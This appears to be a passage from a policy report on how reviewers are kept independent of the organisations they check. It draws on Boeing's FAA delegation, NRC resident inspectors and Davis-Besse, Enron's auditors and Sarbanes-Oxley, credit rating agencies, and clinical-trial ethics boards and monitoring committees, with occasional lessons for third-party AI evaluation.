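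The law also bars supervisors at companies that build large aircraft from interfering with a unit member's work, and the FAA can fine those who do. The definition of interference, printed in FindLaw's *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members*, covers harassment and threats, as well as duties that conflict with the work done for the FAA. Kucera's double role would probably meet the definition, but the ban would not apply to supervisors at his employer, General Electric, because it makes engines.

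The same law set up the expert panel, which worked from March 2023 to February 2024. It read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, analysed seven surveys and held over 250 interviews. By then Boeing had moved the management of its unit members away from the design engineers and business units. The panel found that this had reduced but not ended the opportunities for interference and retaliation, because managers could still punish unit members through their salary and furlough ranking. Some members reported that their assignments had changed without their asking.

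Despite the reform, some engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. The company supervisor who influenced a unit member's pay and career also took part in the annual audit of that member's work for the FAA. Boeing could not give the panel any measurements showing whether its changes had worked. Executives had little financial stake in whether they did, since product safety made up about 4% of their annual bonus for 2022.

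Greater separation also made some unit members and designers reluctant to discuss compliance with each other, in case the conversation looked like interference. A designer who would once have asked an experienced unit member for advice early on might now discover a compliance problem only at the end, when changing the design costs much more.

The panel also criticized the FAA. Agency staff described cases in which FAA managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the unit member and the FAA's own oversight team without consulting either. This finding is more credible because the panel had a conflict of interest that could have discouraged such criticism. The law reserved a seat for an FAA employee who had overseen a maker of large aircraft, and the person who filled it managed the office that oversees Boeing. However, Boeing's lawyers had briefed some of the interviewees beforehand,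 so the panel may have heard less than employees knew.

The FAA accepted all 53 recommendations in its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing's Delegated Workforce* reported that 24.1% of respondents expressed some concern in a later survey, which Boeing commissioned from an outside firm. That is lower than the 2016 and 2021 figures, but the surveys may not have asked the same questions.

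### Alternate weeks

The FAA withdrew only part of Boeing's authority. It took back the last step, issuing the airworthiness certificate for each finished aircraft, for the 737 MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022. According to View from the Wing, FAA officials tried to return this step in 2023, but the Transportation Department's inspector general later found that they had no objective criteria for doing so and had relied on only three inspections of the 787. The plan stalled after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight in January 2024.

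In September 2025 the FAA began a more cautious arrangement in which Boeing's unit members issued the certificates one week and FAA inspectors the next. FAA (2026) reported "comparable production quality findings" from both groups over eight months. Boeing has issued all the certificates for both models since 20 July 2026. The FAA renewed Boeing's wider authority for three years in May 2025.

Regulators rarely get to compare company reviewers with their own staff on the same work, so this was a useful test. But Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing the two and that a bad result would keep it from regaining the authority it wanted. Issuing the certificates is also mostly a routine check that an aircraft matches its approved design. The MAX crashes came from the design itself, and design reviewers have more discretion and can delay a whole programme by refusing approval. Equal results in the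 factory are therefore weak evidence that a unit member would resist pressure over a future system like MCAS.

### Inspectors who work for the regulator

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began posting resident inspectors to power plants in the late 1970s and extended the programme after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. An operating site normally has at least two. They walk through the plant, watch the control room, follow maintenance and read the plant's own reports of problems. Specialists from the regional office join them for larger inspections.

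Resident inspectors have the kind of access that METR had to negotiate. The plant must give them a free office and let them go wherever its regular employees can go, subject to the normal security and radiation rules. Its staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived.

The NRC protects its inspectors' independence mainly through personnel rules, including a limit of seven years at one site. The limit reduces the risk that inspectors grow too close to plant staff, but it also moves them when they know the plant best. Seven years is still long enough to make friends, and an inspector's children may go to school with the children of plant staff.

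Inspectors, their spouses and their minor children may not own shares in any company on a list the NRC keeps, which includes the owners of power plants. The ban covers the whole industry, not just the plant under inspection, so it avoids the gap in Apollo Research's recusal rule. The rules on later jobs are weaker. Federal law stops former inspectors from representing a plant owner before the NRC on matters they handled, but it does not generally stop them from working for that owner.

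The plants pay for nearly all of this. Congress requires the NRC to recover most of its budget from the companies it licenses, which pay an annual fee for each reactor and an hourly charge for inspections. The money goes to the Treasury, and Congress decides how much the agency may spend. A plant cannot choose its inspector or refuse to pay, so the fees give it no leverage over an individual finding. The fees do give the industry as a whole a reason to lobby for a smaller regulator. In 1998 Senator Pete Domenici, who chaired the subcommittee that set the NRC's budget, threatened to cut that budget by about a third unless the agency changed how it regulated. The NRC later overhauled its inspection programme.

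### The plant's own review committee

Nuclear plants also review themselves. Traditionally a committee of senior staff, often chaired by the plant manager, examines changes to procedures and equipment. A second board, usually made up of people from the wider company and from outside it, then reviews the plant's safety decisions.

An industry standard from 1976, which the NRC endorsed, set the membership rules for that second board. The board must have at least five members, and only a minority may belong to the organisation that runs the plant. No member may have been directly responsible for the work under review. These rules let people who know the reactor take part but prevent them from outvoting the other members. An AI developer could apply the same limit to its product teams. But the company still appoints and pays the members, and its executives can ignore the board's advice.

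| | Boeing's unit members | NRC resident inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the reviewer? | Boeing, with FAA approval of each new member since 2022 | The NRC |
| Who pays them? | Boeing | The NRC, which recovers most of its budget from the plants |
| Who can remove them? | Boeing can change their job; the FAA can withdraw their authority, but rarely does | The NRC, which must move them on after seven years |
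| What may they see? | Boeing's evidence on the items delegated to them | Almost anything on site, without notice |
| Who must act on their findings? | Boeing, which needs their approval on delegated items, though FAA managers have overruled them | The plant; the NRC can fine it or order it to shut down |
| Who may publish? | Findings go to Boeing and the FAA, not the public | The NRC publishes inspection reports, apart from sensitive security matters |

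The resident inspector is better placed in almost every row. The next case shows how much can go wrong even so.

### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers repairing cracked nozzles on the reactor vessel lid at Davis-Besse, an Ohio nuclear plant then run by FirstEnergy, found a cavity about the size of a football. Boric acid in the cooling water had leaked through a crack and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a layer of stainless steel less than half an inch thick, which was never meant to hold the pressure, kept the cooling water in.

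Signs of the leak had been visible for years. Rust from it clogged the filters on the plant's radiation monitors so quickly that staff had to change them every other day instead of once a month. In the spring of 2000, when the reactor was shut for refuelling, a plant report included photographs of rust-coloured deposits on the lid. The plant restarted without cleaning all of them off. The NRC's inspector general later found that agency staff at the site had known about the report but had not understood what it meant.

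The usual threats to independence do not explain this failure well. The inspectors did not work for FirstEnergy, could not own its shares and could have looked at whatever they wanted. But they were generalists with little training in this kind of corrosion. The plant also had a good reputation, so the regional office gave more attention to plants that seemed worse. An evaluator inside an AI company could fail in the same way, by reading a log that contains evidence of a problem and mistaking that evidence for noise.

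In August 2001, after other plants had found cracked nozzles, NRC headquarters asked operators of similar reactors about theirs and wanted the most vulnerable plants inspected by the end of the year. FirstEnergy asked for more time. NRC staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse down, but the agency accepted a compromise that let the plant run until 16 February 2002. In December 2002 the inspector general concluded that the agency had made this decision largely to reduce the financial impact on FirstEnergy, and that it seemed to demand absolute proof of danger before it would close a plant. Richard Meserve, the NRC's chairman, rejected these conclusions and defended the staff's decision as a proper judgement about safety.

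If the inspector general was right, officials with no stake in the company still gave its costs too much weight. Requiring FirstEnergy to show that the lid was sound before the reactor could keep running might have prevented that, but rules on pay and shares would not have.

The officials also had bad information. In 2006 FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary accepted that its employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC about the earlier inspections of the lid, and agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution. The plant's own review boards had not stopped the restart in 2000 or corrected what the company told the NRC. A resident inspector could have exposed the false statements by comparing them with the photographs in the plant's files.

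## Financial auditors and credit rating agencies

Unlike the inspectors at Davis-Besse, who had no financial tie to the plant but did not understand what they saw, the accountants at Arthur Andersen understood much of what was wrong at Enron, a Texas energy company. The firm approved Enron's accounts anyway. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, gave up auditing public companies the following August. Congress responded with detailed rules on auditors' independence but left companies paying their own auditors. Credit rating agencies, which grade the risk that a borrower will not repay, also earn most of their money from the organisations they grade.

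### What Enron bought from Andersen

Companies that sell shares to the public must have an outside accounting firm audit their accounts every year, and investors who never see the books rely on the firm's opinion. Andersen audited Enron but also sold it advice and did internal audit work for it. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, according to a U.S. Senate subcommittee report (2002).

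Some of the advice concerned deals that Andersen's auditors then had to judge. In 2000 Enron began a series of four deals, called the Raptors, to avoid reporting losses on investments that might fall in value. It set up separate entities that promised to cover the losses. An entity counted as separate only if an independent outsider put money into it. Each time, $30 million came from LJM2, a partnership run by Enron's own finance chief, and Enron promised to return the money within six months with $10 million on top. Once Enron had paid, the entity had little to cover losses with except claims on Enron's own stock, so Enron was in effect insuring itself.

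Andersen accepted the $30 million as independent money and agreed that Enron could use the promised payments to offset its losses. Within a year, Enron had kept almost $1 billion of losses out of its results. Andersen charged about $1.3 million for its work on the Raptors and $5.7 million for advice on Enron's LJM and Chewco partnerships. In autumn 2001, Andersen decided that the Raptor accounting it had supported broke the rules, and Enron had to reduce its shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion.

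An auditor who objected earlier would have had to tell a client that the advice it had bought from the auditor's own firm was wrong, which is a severe self-review threat. Objecting could also damage an auditor's career. Carl Bass, a senior Andersen partner, had questioned some of Enron's accounting, and in March 2001 Andersen removed him from his oversight role there at Enron's request. An email from February 2001, later released by Congress, shows that Andersen partners had discussed whether to keep Enron as a client and noted that its fees might reach $100 million a year.

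Enron's audit committee, the directors responsible for overseeing the auditor, said it knew nothing of these doubts. Its chair, Robert Jaedicke, rarely had contact with Andersen outside official meetings, and the other members whom Senate staff interviewed had never contacted the firm about Enron outside those meetings. When a senator asked Jaedicke whether he had ever known an auditor to volunteer that it was too close to management, he said no, and that such auditors "would not last very long". One director, Lord Wakeham, had worried that Andersen was too close to Enron's managers, but Enron was paying him $72,000 a year for consulting on top of his director's fees.

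An inquiry by Enron's own board found that Andersen had failed in its professional duties, according to CNNMoney's *Enron scathed in report* (2002). The board had an obvious reason to spread the blame, and the Senate report found that directors themselves had known about many of the risky deals. It is also hard to tell how much the consulting mattered, because without it Andersen would still have had $25 million a year in audit fees to lose.

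### The Sarbanes-Oxley rules

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002 first restricted consulting by auditors. Under the U.S. Code, an auditor may not sell its audit client bookkeeping, financial systems, valuations, actuarial work, outsourced internal audit, management services, investment banking or legal services. The ban mainly reduces the self-review threat, though barring legal and banking work also reduces the advocacy threat. The client's audit committee may approve other services, such as tax advice, but the company must disclose these approvals to investors. The rules would have stopped Andersen from doing Enron's internal audits. It is less clear how they would have applied to its work on the Raptors, because auditors still have to tell clients how to account for planned deals, and in doing so they can end up helping to design them.

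The partner in charge of an audit and the partner who reviews it must leave after five years in a row, to limit their familiarity with the client, but the firm may stay indefinitely. Congress ordered a study of whether companies should have to change firms too, and the Government Accountability Office concluded in 2003 that this was probably not the most efficient way to strengthen independence. The European Union, however, has since 2016 required most listed companies to change auditors after ten years, with extensions if they put the work out to tender.

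The cooling-off period addresses self-interest as well as familiarity, since an auditor who hopes for a job with the client has a reason to please it. A firm may not audit a company whose chief executive, finance chief, controller or chief accounting officer worked on that company's audit for the firm within the past year. Hiring an auditor into one of these jobs sooner would force the company to change audit firms, so both sides have a reason to wait. But one year is short, given that Enron's chief accounting officer, Richard Causey, had come from Andersen about ten years before Enron collapsed.

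Congress reduced the intimidation threat by changing who hires the auditor. The audit committee now appoints, pays and oversees the firm and settles its disputes with management, so a finance chief can no longer dismiss the firm alone. Committee members may not accept consulting fees from the company, a rule that would have forced Wakeham to choose between his fees and his seat. The committee must also set up a way for employees to report accounting concerns anonymously, and the company must pay for any advisers the committee wants.

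An older law gives auditors a duty that Boeing's unit members lacked. If an auditor finds a serious illegal act and neither the managers nor the board corrects it, the auditor must report this to the board, which has one business day to inform the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. If the board fails to do so, the auditor must give the SEC its report, even if it resigns. Investors cannot sue the auditor over what it reports. The duty has existed since 1995 and so applied to Andersen, but it is of little use when the auditor has persuaded itself that the accounts are acceptable.

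### Shares and dependence on one client

The SEC bans auditors from owning any shares in a company they audit. The ban covers the audit team, the managers above it, the partners in the lead partner's office, and their spouses and dependants. It removes the most obvious form of self-interest, but it is narrower than the ban for nuclear inspectors because an auditor may still own shares in the client's competitors.

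Regulators also limit how much of a firm's income may come from one client, because a firm that depends on a client's fees may put its own interests first or give in to pressure from the client. In Britain, a firm may not audit a listed company that regularly provides more than 10% of its fee income, or an unlisted company that regularly provides more than 15%. IESBA's international code is milder. If a listed client provides more than 15% of a firm's fees for two years running, the firm must tell the client's board and consider having an outside accountant review the audit before it signs. If this continues for five years, the firm must normally resign. A firm that regularly earns £5 million of its £40 million in fees (12.5%) from one listed client would therefore have to give up the audit under the British rule, but would not reach the international threshold.

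Andersen would have passed both benchmarks, because Enron provided less than 1% of its worldwide revenue of more than $8 billion. Andersen's Houston office and the lead partner, David Duncan, depended on Enron much more. Under IESBA's code, firms should consider how much a single office or partner depends on a client, but the code sets no percentage for either.

### A public inspector

Accounting firms used to review each other's work. A month after Enron went bankrupt, Deloitte published a review that found satisfactory quality controls at Andersen, Enron's auditor. For auditors of listed companies, Sarbanes-Oxley replaced this system with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit body under the SEC that writes auditing standards, inspects firms and can punish them. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and the others at least every three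 years, and publishes a report on each inspection. Accounting firms neither choose nor pay their inspectors. Public companies and broker-dealers fund the PCAOB through a compulsory fee, most recently $306 million according to Canadian Accountant.

Auditors have also found ways to influence inspections of their work. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, planned to inspect. The lists came first from a former PCAOB inspector whom KPMG had hired, and then from people still working at the regulator. KPMG staff went back over some of those audits to hide flaws. In 2019, KPMG paid a $50 million penalty for this and for cheating on training exams.

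Politicians have more direct power over the PCAOB, which inspects audit firms. Congress had allowed the SEC to remove the board's members only for cause, but the Supreme Court struck down that protection in 2010. In July 2025 the board's chair, Erica Williams, left, apparently at the request of the SEC's chairman. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget.

### Have the rules improved audits?

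Audit inspection results in the US have improved sharply since 2023. The PCAOB, the US audit regulator, counts an audit as deficient when the auditor signed the opinion without enough evidence for it, even if the accounts were correct. The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) reports deficiencies in 46% of the audits inspected in 2023. The rate fell to 38% in 2024 and 23% in 2025, according to *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026). The 2025 rate was 8% for the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), which audit about 80% of the US stock market by value.

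Inspectors choose most audits by risk, so these rates do not describe audits in general. The rates also depend on how strict the inspectors are. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025) gives Big Four rates of 12% in 2020 and 26% in 2022. The pandemic and the arrival of Williams, who had promised tougher oversight, may each explain part of that rise.

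George Kramer, who was a lawyer at the PCAOB for 12 years, doubts the latest fall in deficiency rates. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), he puts the odds that chance explains the Big Four's improvement from 2024 to 2025 at 1 in 14,000. EY's deficiency rate dropped from 28% to 5%. Firms may contest draft findings before publication, and Kramer suspects that the new board removed some. The board dated all four reports on the same day the year before, but this time it dated them over nine weeks, with EY's last. He admits that he is speculating, since the law keeps the process secret. But the PCAOB's chair, the chair's chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all used to work at EY, and neither body has said whether they recused themselves from EY's report.

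EY attributes its better inspection results to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, according to Ho and Flook (2026), *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*. Many smaller American firms also improved, which could reflect either better audits or gentler inspections. But the PCAOB's deficiency rate for foreign members of the global accounting networks rose from 24% to 26%. A survey of audit regulators around the world also found more audits with problems in 2025, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*. Better technology across the networks should have helped the foreign members too, so the American improvement probably has a cause particular to the United States.

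Other changes suggest a less strict regulator. The SEC and the PCAOB brought 39 enforcement actions against auditors in 2025, a third fewer than in 2024 (The Brattle Group, *Brattle Report Finds Auditor Enforcement Fell Sharply in 2025*, 2026). In June 2026 the PCAOB proposed dropping a requirement that the largest firms have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls (Corso, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*, 2026). Its chair also wants inspectors to use firms' own assessments to find risky audits (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program*, 2026). This could point inspectors to problems they would otherwise miss, but it would also give the firms some influence over where inspectors look.

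Academic research offers better evidence that inspection works. Some countries long refused to let PCAOB inspectors in, so only some foreign auditors of US-listed companies faced inspection. Phillip Lamoreaux's *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016) found that auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls. Their clients also manipulated earnings less. Auditors escaped inspection mainly because of their governments' policies, so these differences are less likely to come from bad auditors choosing to avoid scrutiny.

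The evidence for partner rotation is also fairly good. In *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (2014), Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang used Chinese data that record the corrections auditors make to a client's draft accounts. Auditors made more corrections in a departing partner's last year and in the successor's first. A departing partner has a reason to fix problems in the files because the successor will soon read them.

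Support for the consulting ban is weaker. In *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* (2004), William Kinney, Zoe-Vonna Palmrose and Susan Scholz examined companies that had to correct their published accounts before Sarbanes-Oxley. They found no consistent link between corrections and what a company had paid its auditor for financial systems or internal audit work. Companies that bought tax services from their auditor made fewer corrections. Auditors may learn useful things about a client from other work, and few clients resemble Enron. The ban may still be worth having to protect the appearance of independence, since investors cannot tell which consulting contracts are harmless.

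Under all of these rules, the client still pays the auditor. An audit committee is more independent than a finance chief, but its members also answer to shareholders, who may not welcome a finding that past profits were overstated. The PCAOB spoke to more than 250 audit committee chairs in 2025, and Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year* reports that informal discussions with management still play a meaningful role in how the chairs assess auditors. The chairs also valued having the same audit team from year to year, which rotation interrupts. Assigning auditors at random would take the choice away from the client. For AI, Brundage and colleagues want developers and auditors to explore other ways of paying for audits, along with cooling-off periods for staff moving in either direction and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the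 PCAOB.

### Credit ratings and the sales desk

Rating agencies missed Enron's problems too. They rated its debt investment grade until four days before the bankruptcy, and a Senate committee examined their failure alongside those of regulators and Wall Street analysts, as the Levin Center's *Congress and the Enron Scandal* recounts.

Until about 1970, investors paid for ratings by subscribing to the agencies' publications. Since then, the issuer (the company or bank that sells the bond) has usually paid. The issuer's managers deal with the agency directly, without an audit committee in between. An issuer can ask several agencies for a preliminary view and hire the most generous one.

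| | Auditors of US listed companies | Issuer-paid rating agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the reviewer? | The client's audit committee | The issuer's managers |
| Who pays them? | The client, at a fee the committee sets | The issuer |
| Who can remove them? | The audit committee | The issuer, by taking its next bond elsewhere |
| What may they see? | The client's books, records and staff | Public information and what the issuer provides |
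| Who must act on their findings? | The client, because the SEC does not accept accounts with a qualified opinion | Nobody directly, though many investors may buy only highly rated bonds |
| Who may publish? | The opinion appears with the accounts; discussions with the committee stay private | The agency publishes its ratings, but an issuer can walk away after a poor preliminary view |

The weakness of this arrangement became obvious in the financial crisis of 2008. Banks had turned home loans into complex securities and paid large fees to have them rated. The agencies gave many of these securities their top grade, and a large number later defaulted. Senate investigators published a 2004 email in which a Standard & Poor's employee arranged a meeting about adjusting the agency's rating criteria because of "the ongoing threat of losing deals". The commercial pressure was on the criteria themselves,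 so an analyst could have applied the adjusted criteria honestly and still produced an inflated rating.

In 2009 the SEC barred people who determine ratings or write rating methods from negotiating fees. Congress wanted a wider separation, and the SEC adopted one in 2014. An agency may not issue or keep a rating if anyone who helped to decide it, or to develop or approve the methods behind it, also takes part in selling or marketing the agency's services or is influenced by sales or marketing considerations. The rule is meant to reduce self-interest among analysts and intimidation by colleagues with sales targets. Small agencies can ask for an exemption, since they may not have enough staff to split the roles.

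The SEC has enforced the rule against both kinds of breach. Morningstar's rating business paid $3.5 million in 2020 after its analysts approached possible clients and arranged meetings with them. Standard & Poor's paid $20 million in 2022 over a 2017 mortgage deal. It had given the issuer early feedback containing a calculation error, and its commercial staff then pressed the analysts, urgently and often, to produce a rating that matched the feedback. The SEC concluded that the salespeople had in effect become part of the rating process. Standard & Poor's reported the matter itself, so its controls worked to some extent, but only after the breach.

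Even when the roles are separated, analysts know who pays their employer. The best historical test comes from the 1970s, when Moody's had begun to charge issuers but Standard & Poor's still charged investors. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), by John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's until 1974, when it also started charging issuers and the difference disappeared. The higher ratings were not necessarily wrong, since Standard & Poor's might have been too harsh before.

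Later studies suggest that payment does distort ratings. Matthias Efing and Harald Hau, in *Structured Debt Ratings* (2015), found that agencies gave better ratings to issuers that brought them more business, especially on very complex deals. Ramin Baghai and Bo Becker, in *Non-Rating Revenue and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), found that agencies in India gave higher ratings to companies that bought other services from them, although those companies defaulted more often. Their study is better evidence for a consulting ban than most of the research on auditors.

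Charging investors instead has its own problems. Subscribers expect to see ratings before the public does, and a pension fund that may hold only highly rated bonds can dislike a downgrade as much as the issuer does. Investor-paid agencies can still be a useful check on issuer-paid ones. Han Xia's *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality of Issuer-Paid Rating Agencies?* (2014) found that after the investor-paid agency Egan-Jones began to rate companies that Standard & Poor's already covered, Standard & Poor's ratings of those companies became more responsive to credit risk, although the issuers were still paying for them.

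## Ethics boards and monitoring committees in medical research

Drug companies choose and pay many of the people who review their clinical trials, much as bond issuers choose and pay rating agencies. But medicine has added a protection that auditors and rating agencies lack. While a trial is running, a small committee can see results that the company cannot.

In the United States, two kinds of panel review a trial's risks to patients. An institutional review board (IRB), often called an ethics board, must approve research on people before it begins and can withdraw its approval later. A data monitoring committee studies the results as they come in and advises the sponsor (the company or institution responsible for the trial) on whether to continue.

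### Who sits on a review board

Congress made review boards a condition of federal health research grants in 1974, two years after the press exposed the Tuskegee study. In that study, the US Public Health Service tracked syphilis in African American men and did not offer them penicillin for almost 30 years after it became the standard treatment.

A board reads the study plan and the consent form. To approve the study, its members must find that it minimizes risks, that the likely benefits justify the remaining risks, and that participants will understand what they are agreeing to. The board can also demand changes or reject the study, and it must review an approved study again at least once a year.

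The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, sets the membership rules for boards that review trials of those products. According to the eCFR's *§ 56.106 Registration* page, as of June 2026 a board needs at least five members from more than one profession. At least one must work mainly in science and at least one mainly outside it. At least one must have no affiliation with the institution that runs the board, either personally or through an immediate relative. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) sets matching requirements for federally funded research.

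An ethics board member with a conflicting interest in a study may not take part in its review, except to give information the board requests. At Florida State University, the member tells the chair about the conflict, stays only to answer questions, and leaves for the discussion and vote.

This form of recusal depends on members disclosing their conflicts. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress. Its report *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) cites a 2015 survey of board members at academic institutions. Among those who had conflicts, 20% did not always disclose them, 32% did not always leave the room and 25% voted anyway. Disclosure had improved since 2005, when 45% did not always disclose. One of the 11 boards that GAO interviewed checks its members against a public register of drug and device companies' payments to doctors, which is safer than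 relying on members to disclose.

The unaffiliated member's seat is also a weaker safeguard than it looks, because the board may vote when that person is absent and the institution's own people can fill all the other seats. The old industry standard for nuclear plants, by contrast, allowed the operator's people only a minority of seats on the outer review board.

### The 2009 undercover test

GAO had already tested the system with a fake study. Its investigators invented a medical device company, a researcher with a forged medical licence, and a device for women recovering from surgery (Kutz 2009, *Human Subjects Research*). The device matched several of FDA's examples of products that pose a significant risk. The investigators sent the study plan to three independent boards, which operate outside the institutions that conduct or sponsor research.

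One board asked for simpler wording in the consent form and then approved the study by seven votes to none. The Scientist's *Trial safety lacking, says GAO* identifies the board as Coast IRB. Its minutes described the device as "probably very safe". The investigators had falsely claimed that FDA had already cleared the device for sale, and the board did not check the claim in FDA's online database. It also never asked for the results of the animal tests mentioned in the plan.

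The other two boards objected strongly. A member of one called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board", and an employee of the other called it "junk". Neither board questioned the forged licence, though, and all three dealt with the company entirely by email or fax.

GAO tried only three boards and chose them partly because they asked for little paperwork, so the result does not mean that a third of boards would approve a dangerous study. Money alone does not explain the approval either, since the two boards that objected were also independent boards selling reviews. But a sponsor needs only one board to agree. BioWorld reported that members of Congress worried about sponsors shopping for a quick and cheap approval, and the test showed that such shopping could work.

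The FDA then found several violations at Coast, according to Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting*. Coast agreed to stop reviewing new FDA-regulated studies and later closed.

GAO also set up a fake review board, with invented officials, a mailbox for an address and advertisements promising "Fast Approval!". A real company asked it for approval to add a clinic to a trial involving invasive surgery. The US health department accepted the fake board's registration online and listed it in a public directory. At the time, the department had three employees to handle about 600 registrations and related applications a month, and its officials told GAO that they did not check whether the information was true. An outsider could easily have mistaken the listing for an endorsement.

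### Boards owned by private investors

Independent boards reviewed 25% of research on investigational drugs in 2012 and 48% in 2021, according to GAO. The pandemic may have exaggerated the rise, because it disrupted research at universities and hospitals. Two companies, WCG and Advarra, did about 92% of the independent boards' reviews in 2021, or roughly 44% of all reviews of such research. Both grew by merging smaller boards, using money from private equity firms, which buy companies to sell them later at a profit.

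Sponsors like independent boards partly because they are fast. Four independent boards told GAO that they took about a week to begin reviewing a study, while three boards at universities and similar institutions took between three and eight weeks. Federal agencies also encouraged using a single board for trials with many sites, and independent boards had the staff for it. Reviews elsewhere are slower partly because some members are volunteers with other jobs, so a faster review is not necessarily careless.

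Most of the 11 experts GAO consulted worried that investors' interest in profit or speed might weaken protection for patients. An investor that owns a review board might want it to please a sponsor that could take its next trial elsewhere. The investor might also hold shares in the drug companies whose trials the board reviews, or sell them advice on designing those trials. Others saw benefits, since private equity had paid for better training and more professional staff.

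The business has since expanded beyond ethics review. WCG (2026) lists data monitoring committees, statistical analysis and patient recruitment among its services, alongside its review boards. A company that helps recruit patients for a trial and also judges whether the recruitment is ethical faces a self-review threat, as Arthur Andersen did at Enron. Congress banned auditors from selling many services to their audit clients, but GAO found no federal requirement that review boards manage conflicts of interest that belong to the organisation rather than to individual members.

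Some of the six independent boards in GAO's sample have their own rules barring members from owning shares in the board's parent company. Five keep people who run the business off the board. Some stop members from seeing the company's finances, or stop investors from seeing which studies the board reviews. These precautions against self-interest and intimidation are sensible, but some experts told GAO there was little evidence that they lead to more ethical decisions.

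The investment firm Blackstone and Canada's public pension fund agreed to take a majority stake in Advarra, with the earlier private equity owners keeping part of it, according to PE Insights. Senator Warren's office (2023) blamed private equity for worsening both the conflicts of interest and the gaps in oversight. GAO's evidence does not establish this, because GAO collected opinions about private equity and did not measure its effect on patients.

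Inspectors could supply better evidence, but they visit few boards. FDA averaged 133 inspections a year between 2010 and 2021, when about 2,300 boards were active. The health department's research protection office aimed for three or four routine inspections a year. FDA later calculated that independent boards reviewed about half of the research it regulates but made up less than 5% of the boards it selected for inspection. Because independent boards are only about 2% of all boards, FDA was not neglecting them relative to their number, but it was relative to the amount of research they review. FDA now plans to inspect each independent board at least every five years, according to GAO's updates on the 2023 findings. The US audit regulator, by comparison, inspects the largest accounting firms every year.

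### Whom FDA would keep off a monitoring committee

A review board approves a trial's plan, usually before anyone has taken the drug, and rarely sees which patients are doing worse once the trial is running. A data monitoring committee, a small group of clinicians with at least one biostatistician, tracks that.

FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) is a draft update to the agency's 2006 guidance, which stands until the update is final. Neither version is binding. FDA requires a committee only for certain emergency research on patients who cannot consent, but it strongly recommends one whenever participants risk death or serious illness.

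The sponsor, or a steering committee that runs the trial, usually appoints the members. FDA advises against anyone with:

- an ongoing financial relationship with the sponsor or a direct competitor, apart from pay for serving on the committee, which rules out the sponsor's staff;
- a financial interest that the result of the trial could substantially affect;
- another role in designing or running the trial;
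- well-known strong views on the treatment, which FDA calls an intellectual conflict of interest.

The bar on ties to competitors covers a conflict that Apollo Research's recusal rule for AI evaluators leaves out. A member paid by a rival drug company might be too quick to recommend stopping a trial. FDA also wants sponsors to consider whether a candidate already serves on a committee for a competing product, since that person would know confidential results from both trials.

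The bar on members with strong views is harder to apply, because the people who know a treatment best have usually formed an opinion of it. The FDA warns that too rigid a definition of independence could exclude the most knowledgeable researchers. It therefore lets the sponsor's staff and the trial's doctors talk to the committee, but only in certain sessions and on certain subjects.

### One interim analysis

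Suppose a company is testing a heart drug on 4,000 patients, half of whom get a placebo. The patients, their doctors and the company do not know who is getting the drug. Before the trial starts, the company and the monitoring committee agree on a charter that sets the dates of the interim analyses, who may attend each part of a meeting, and how strong a result must be to justify stopping early.

The first analysis comes when the trial has results for 2,000 patients. By then, a separate panel, which also does not know who took the drug, has decided which deaths and heart attacks count under the trial's definitions. An independent statistician matches those events to the treatment list and writes two reports. The open report covers matters such as recruitment and drop-outs for all patients together. The closed report compares the patients on the drug with those on the placebo.

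The company's staff may attend the open session. After they leave, the committee reviews the closed report with the statistician. It shows 60 deaths among the 1,000 patients on the drug and 40 among the 1,000 on the placebo. If the drug had no effect on survival, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 4% of the time. The members, including their own biostatistician, then vote, but the statistician who prepared the figures does not.

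A monitoring committee might well recommend stopping a trial if more patients have died on the drug than on the placebo, because the FDA considers it appropriate to demand less proof of harm than of benefit. If 40 patients had died on the drug and 60 on the placebo, the committee would probably let the trial continue. Early results are unstable, and repeated checks raise the risk of a false finding of harm or benefit. If a committee checks a drug that has no effect five times at even intervals, accepting a 5% risk of error each time, it has about a 14% chance of finding a difference that does not exist.

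If a monitoring committee wants a trial to continue, it may tell the company so in a single sentence. If it wants the trial to stop, it explains why and releases only the data the company needs to make a decision. The company can reject the advice, but it must investigate a safety warning to see whether it has to report the problem to the FDA. The FDA also wants companies to report every safety recommendation.

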